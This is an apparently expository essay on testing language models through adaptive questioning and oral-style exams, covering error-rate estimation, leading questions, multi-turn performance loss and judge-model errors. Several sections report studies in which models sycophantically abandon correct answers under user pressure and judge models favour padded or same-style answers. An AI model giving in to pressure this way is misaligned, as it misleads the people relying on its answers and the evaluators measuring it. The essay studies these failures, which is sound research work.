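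In their main game, with six models, each questioner saw only its own past questions and its own scores on them, so it could not pursue an opponent's failures. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with MMLU-Pro. That is much higher than in the tournament of Chen and colleagues, but these six models ranged from 42% to 84% on MMLU-Pro, which makes agreement easier. Questions from the four weaker models also reliably separated the two stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. A model can write such questions without being able to answer them if a computer can check the answers.

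Adapting the questions has a clearer benefit in studies that count failures than in studies that rank models. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) had a questioner model read a tested model's answers, guess what kind of question the tested model would get wrong, and write new questions to test the guess. They found, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 3.5 linked progress in quantum computing too closely to progress towards human-level AI. They also compared three versions of the questioner. One saw the tested model's reasoning and which answers were right, another saw only which answers were right, and a third saw a random selection of questions. On legal reasoning tasks, seeing the tested model's reasoning led to harder questions, but it did not help consistently in classifying polite and impolite remarks or in multiple-choice questions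 about common falsehoods.

Following a candidate's reasoning may therefore help mainly when there is reasoning to follow. But harder questions don't necessarily reveal a gap specific to the candidate. Brown and colleagues found that weaker models usually also failed questions written to make a strong model fail, as you would expect if many of the questions were just difficult.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tests AI assistants that answer questions about meetings, comparing random probing with a search that learns from earlier results. The search found 2.5 times as many failures per question. Of the failures it collected, 124 were common to all the models tested, so adapting to a model can uncover problems that are not specific to it. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) had a language model search for difficult topics, and its questions produced 22% more errors than existing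 benchmarks did. Those questions were new as well as targeted, so the targeting may not explain all of the extra errors.

### Search first, then test again

A search that keeps the worst results will pick up chance failures along with real weaknesses. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 kinds of question half the time, and a tester tries each kind three times. The model will fail all three tries on about 125 kinds, and the tester may conclude that it can't do them at all. If the tester asked more questions of those kinds, the model would fail about half of them.

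*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) presents a search that guards against this. The search generates questions from templates and keeps a confidence interval for each template's failure rate. It draws most of its questions from templates that look hard or uncertain, but keeps trying new ones, some at random. It certifies a template as a weakness only when the lower end of its interval passes a threshold, such as a failure rate of 90%.

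They tried it on GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, with 20,000 questions for each of three benchmarks, then tested the worst templates again until each had at least 200 answers. On two of the benchmarks, the model failed the ten worst templates over 99% of the time, and the new failure rates for all of the top 100 fell within the original intervals. When the tester instead spread the same number of questions evenly, some templates that had looked very hard turned out to be only moderately hard. On the third benchmark, a multiple-choice test in economics, the results were noisier because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right.

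The search finds different failures depending on its objective. On a benchmark of reasoning problems, Lundy and colleagues ran it once to find the highest failure rate and once to find failures that were surprising for such simple problems. Of the 100 worst templates in each run, only 6 appeared in both. The search for the highest failure rate mostly returned long chains of steps, which many candidates would fail. The other search mostly returned problems only two or three steps deep, and the model still failed the ten worst of these 91% of the time. The simple failures are more informative about understanding, because length alone can't explain them.

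Certification uses hundreds of new questions to show that a failure is repeatable, so it goes further than the earlier calculation for telling a gap from a slip. It doesn't show why the model fails or how often people will ask it such questions.

### From failures found to an error rate

Suppose that a questioner finds 10 failures in 50 questions, a rate of 20%, while a random sample of 50 ordinary questions contains only 1, a rate of 2%. Both can be accurate. Imagine that a tenth of what people ask the model concerns contracts, and that it gets 20% of those questions wrong and everything else right. A questioner that discovers this and asks only about contracts will find about 10 failures in 50. The error rate in use is

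0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.02

Someone who took 20% as the error rate in ordinary use would expect 2,000 mistakes in 10,000 questions, when there would be about 200, or 2%. But for a lawyer who asks only about contracts, 20% is the relevant rate, and 2% would be far too low.

The random sample also has weaknesses. If the true error rate is 2%, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that 50 random questions will contain no failures. If they contain one, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from less than 0.1% to about 11%, and one failure isn't enough to show that contracts are the problem. A search is much better at locating the weakness, but estimating how often it causes errors requires a random sample.

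The example also assumes that the questioner's contract questions are typical of the ones people ask. An adversarial questioner will prefer unusually hard questions, so the 20% figure may overstate how often the model fails, even on contracts. And if the same misleading phrase caused all ten failures, the questioner has found only one gap.

A tester can combine the two methods by using the search only to decide where to look. The tester then draws new questions at random, some about contracts and some about everything else, and weights the results by how often people ask each kind. If 10% of the questions people ask are about contracts, and the model gets 12 of 100 new contract questions and 1 of 100 others wrong, the estimated error rate in use is 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 2.1%.

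## When does the conversation itself distort the result?

The error rates in the last section hold only if each answer reflects what the candidate knows. In a conversation, answers also depend on what the examiner says. A hint can make a candidate look better than it is, and an unfounded objection can make it look worse.

### How an examiner gives the answer away

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had two people each whisper a number to the horse, so that neither of them knew the sum, and Hans usually got it wrong. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and that Hans stopped tapping when they unintentionally straightened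 up at the right number.

A candidate in a typed exam can't read the examiner's posture, but the wording of the questions can give away the answers in the same way. Suppose a candidate says that a ray of light leaves a flat sheet of glass parallel to its original path. The examiner asks whether this is because the second face bends the ray back by as much as the first face bent it, and the candidate agrees. The examiner then asks whether the ray would still come out parallel if the two faces were at an angle, and the candidate says no. Both answers are right, but someone who knows nothing about refraction could have given them.

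| Leading question | What gives the answer away | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| "Is that because the second face bends it back by the same amount?" | It contains the explanation | "Why does it come out parallel?" |
| "Would it still come out parallel if the faces were at an angle?" | "Still" suggests that the answer is no | "The faces now meet at 10 degrees. Describe the ray's path." |
| "Are you sure about the second face?" | It shows where the mistake is | "What happens at each face?" |

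Language models are very responsive to leading questions. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) objected to the answers of three small open models, sometimes naming an alternative answer and sometimes not. Naming one raised the share of final answers that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points in five tests. When Llama 3.1 8B was wrong and the user named the right answer, the model adopted it over 95% of the time. An examiner who named the right answer in this way would wrongly conclude that the model could correct its own mistakes.

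Feedback can raise a candidate's score even if it doesn't give the answer. Suppose a candidate knows 60 of the 100 answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, which gives it about 70 right. If the examiner asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, the candidate can infer that its answer was wrong and pick another option. Its score rises to about 80 after one round and 90 after two, although it still knows only 60 answers. An examiner can avoid this by challenging right answers as often as wrong ones.

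Researchers can adapt Pfungst's precaution to AI examiners by having one model write the questions without access to the reference answers and another do the marking. This is only a partial safeguard, because a strong questioner will often be able to produce the correct answer anyway.

### Counting the hints

In dynamic assessment, the examiner deliberately teaches during the test and observes how the candidate responds. Ann Brown and Joseph Campione, who studied children's learning in the 1980s, used a version called graduated prompts. The examiner prepares a series of hints, from vague to explicit, and gives the next one only when the child is stuck. The score is the number of hints the child needs. Brown and Campione then gave the children altered problems and counted the hints again to see how well the learning carried over.

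For the sheet of glass, the hints might be:

1. Draw the whole path of the ray.
2. Look at what happens at each face.
3. The ray bends at the second face too.
4. The second bend is equal and opposite to the first, because the faces are parallel.

An examiner who records only the final explanation would treat a candidate who explains the parallel ray unaided the same as one who needs three hints. Counting the hints distinguishes them, but some hints help more than others, so needing four is not twice as bad as needing two.

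A tester who uses graduated prompts with AI models also needs a control in which the model gets a second attempt after being told only "Try again". Kim and colleagues' study lacked this control. GPT-4o also made up the hints during the study, so different candidates got different amounts of help. Preparing the hints in advance avoids this problem.

### Giving up a right answer

Challenging a model can also make it abandon a correct answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models questions from seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies, then challenged each answer, right or wrong, in one of five ways. Over 67,640 short conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

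| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 |
| A user with a PhD in linguistics disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 |

All ten models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. They lost accuracy anyway, mainly because they had more right answers to lose.

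Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, turns this into a rule. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and *k* the share of its right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak

so a challenge raises accuracy only if *a* is below c / (c + k). Lee tested this on small open models, using multiple-choice questions and the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3 4B began with 66% of its MMLU answers right. When its reply could be no longer than 96 tokens, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy hardly changed. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. The second pair of rates gives a break-even accuracy of about 76%. A model with the same rates that started at 90% would lose about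 8 points, so a challenge that helps a mediocre candidate can hurt a good one.

In the 2023 experiment, half of the models' replies to a challenge were 36 words or shorter. The models may have lost accuracy partly because they reconsidered their answers without working anything out.

Studies differ widely in how often pressure changes a model's answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models abandoned about 42% of their right answers under pressure and corrected only 12% to 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's rule, such pressure would help only a model whose initial accuracy was below about 25%. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false counter-claims changed 15% to 34%.

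The most detailed study of leading models is *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with eleven models about 760,000 times. They also ran the same conversations without the user's objection, so they could subtract the answers that the model would have changed anyway.

User pressure did not change Claude Opus 5's verdicts on moral questions. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 was affected more by doubt (22 points) than by the opposite opinion (13 points). Across ten models, how a model ranked under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to how it ranked under the other.

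On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to at least 70% after four of the six polite objections, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing working, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, it was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Counting changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's checking from Haiku's giving in.

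An examiner could therefore learn more by asking the model to redo the calculation than by expressing doubt. A model that never changes its answer isn't showing understanding either, because it can't correct its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving in without new information from correcting a mistake after seeing evidence, and warns that suppressing the first can weaken the second.

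### Losing track over many turns

Models can also do badly because the information they need is spread over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 tasks of six kinds, including programming and school maths, into pieces. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message, so a model might not learn about the melting until the end.

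The researchers ran each task ten times in each of three formats with each of 15 models, for a total of over 200,000 conversations. Models performed 39% worse on average with the split version than with the original. When they got the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often proposed a full solution before they had all the facts and then relied on it too heavily. If anything, the design favored the models, because they got several tries and a conversation ended as soon as one was right.

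Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, including newer ones.

| Model | Loss when the task is split (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.4 |

These losses can't be compared directly with those from 2025, when GPT-4o's average over the six kinds of task fell by about 28 points. Within the new study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, so the problem seems to have shrunk but not disappeared. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on the complete tasks but not the smallest loss.

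To find out whether a model's own earlier replies were misleading it, Li and colleagues replaced them with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but they rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 13 on programming, where the earlier replies probably contained useful work.

Other results suggest that the loss has little to do with knowledge of the subject. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to miscommunication between user and model. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training that raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split tasks from 45% to 72%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents and found that at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message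 performance.

Falling scores in ordinary conversations are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 to 59 after the first question, but the later questions were different and may have been harder.

An oral exam made up of self-contained questions should suffer less from this problem. It is worse when the examiner refers back to earlier turns, as in "go back to the prism, but use the angle from before". Restating the facts helps. On four of the task types, GPT-4o scored 59% when the information was split across messages, 77% when a final message repeated all of it, and 93% when it got everything at the start.

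### When the examiner is wrong

If an examiner's reference answers are wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a candidate who answers everything correctly scores 95, while one who makes only the same five mistakes scores 100.

Access to a correct solution doesn't prevent such mistakes. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a user who comments on another model's programs. Although Claude could see a correct solution, it was wrong about whether the program worked in 4% to 23% of cases, depending on the test and the style of feedback. Each session ended once the program was correct, so in most of these errors Claude probably accepted a faulty program. GPT-4o classified the feedback, and some of the counted errors may be its misclassifications.

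AI judges do better when the task is simple. Gupta and colleagues used a small model to judge whether a candidate had changed its answer, and four people checked 48 of the replies. The judge agreed with the majority (a kappa of 0.70) at least as well as the people agreed with one another (0.63). Laban and Hayashi found that their AI user and graders made errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations they inspected, and that these errors hurt the candidate in fewer than 2%.

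A judge model may also favour long answers. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, GPT-3.5 preferred answers padded with reworded repetition over the originals 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. A judge may also favour answers written in its own style, so a judge from a different developer than the model being tested is safer.

Marking errors matter most when the model is strong. In *LivingArena*, for example, the judges marked 98.6% of GPT-5.5's answers as correct. If they had wrongly failed 1 in 100 of its correct answers, that would explain about 70% of its recorded failures. For a model that fails a third of the questions, the same error rate would hardly matter. Questions whose answers a computer can check, like those in *SKATE*, avoid much of this problem.

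### Does a conversation measure another skill?

A low score in a conversation may also mean that the conversation requires a different ability. Pan and colleagues gave ten models fixed and interactive versions of three programming tests. In the interactive version, they cut each problem down to one sentence, so the model had to learn the missing details from feedback. It had up to five rounds to revise its program. The table shows the average percentage of checks that the programs passed.

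| Test | Full problem, one attempt | Feedback in a paragraph | Feedback as suggested code |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 33.5% | 38.1% | 42.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% |
| ClassEval | 71.4% | 67.9% | 75.9% |

The models' rankings often changed, and on LiveCodeBench some models moved four places. The best models generally stayed near the top, while the weaker ones moved more. Some of the movement may be due to chance, since the LiveCodeBench sample had only 70 problems.

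The changes suggest that programming from a full description and programming from feedback are partly different skills, but they don't show that the interactive ranking is a better guide to which models understand programming. The interactive version gave the models extra attempts and help from a simulated user with access to the solution, which is probably why some scores were higher than those for the full problem.

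*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models on two large question sets, conversational games such as Taboo, and tests of separate mental abilities. The games separated the models more sharply. For example, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B did about equally well on the question sets but very differently in some of the games. A wider spread makes models easier to rank, but it doesn't show what the games measure.

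The tests of mental abilities were meant to answer that. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both the question sets and the games, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games. This is plausible because a player has to keep track of earlier moves and guess what a partner means. But there were only eight models, and with 11 abilities each compared with both kinds of test, about one of the 22 correlations would be significant by chance.

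In *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the candidate asks the questions instead. In one part, the candidate reads a strange short story and has 20 turns to work out the hidden explanation. A judge who knows the explanation replies only "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant", which limits how much each reply can reveal. None of the six models solved any of the 46 puzzles without asking questions. With questions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30%, GPT-5 mini 17% and Qwen3-Max 4%.

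These puzzles test how well a model looks for information, a useful ability but different from explaining a subject to an examiner. The maths part is closer to an exam with hints, because the judge can confirm whether a step is right. Yue and colleagues compare it with repeated unaided attempts of similar total length and conclude that the unaided attempts underestimate models' ability, but some of the difference must come from the judge's help.

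### What should the record contain?

In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) propose standards for such tests. They call a test interactive only if the candidate's earlier actions affect what it meets next and this effect matters for the judgement. They recommend a conventional test whenever the final answers alone can support the conclusion. The table applies their main standards to an oral examination of an AI model.

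| Standard | What a tester would report |
|---|---|
| Describe the whole system | The model, its settings, and any tools or memory it could use |
| Describe the procedure | How the examiner chose questions, what help it could give, and when it had to stop |
| Keep the evidence | Every question, hint, answer and mark, in order |
| Score different things separately | First answers, answers after help, and recovery from mistakes |
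| Vary the conditions | Results from repeated runs and with other examiners and judges |

Lee recommends that evaluators who challenge a model's answers report both the share of wrong answers it corrects and the share of right answers it abandons, because a single count of changed answers mixes the two.

The log should also include the examiner's exact words, because small details can change the result. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the answer's format from the objection to the original question and slightly reworded it, Qwen2.5 3B gave up right answers 19 points more often, and Qwen3 4B gave them up 8 points less often. With a complete log, another tester can restart the conversation just before a doubtful hint or objection, leave it out, and see whether the candidate gives the same answer.
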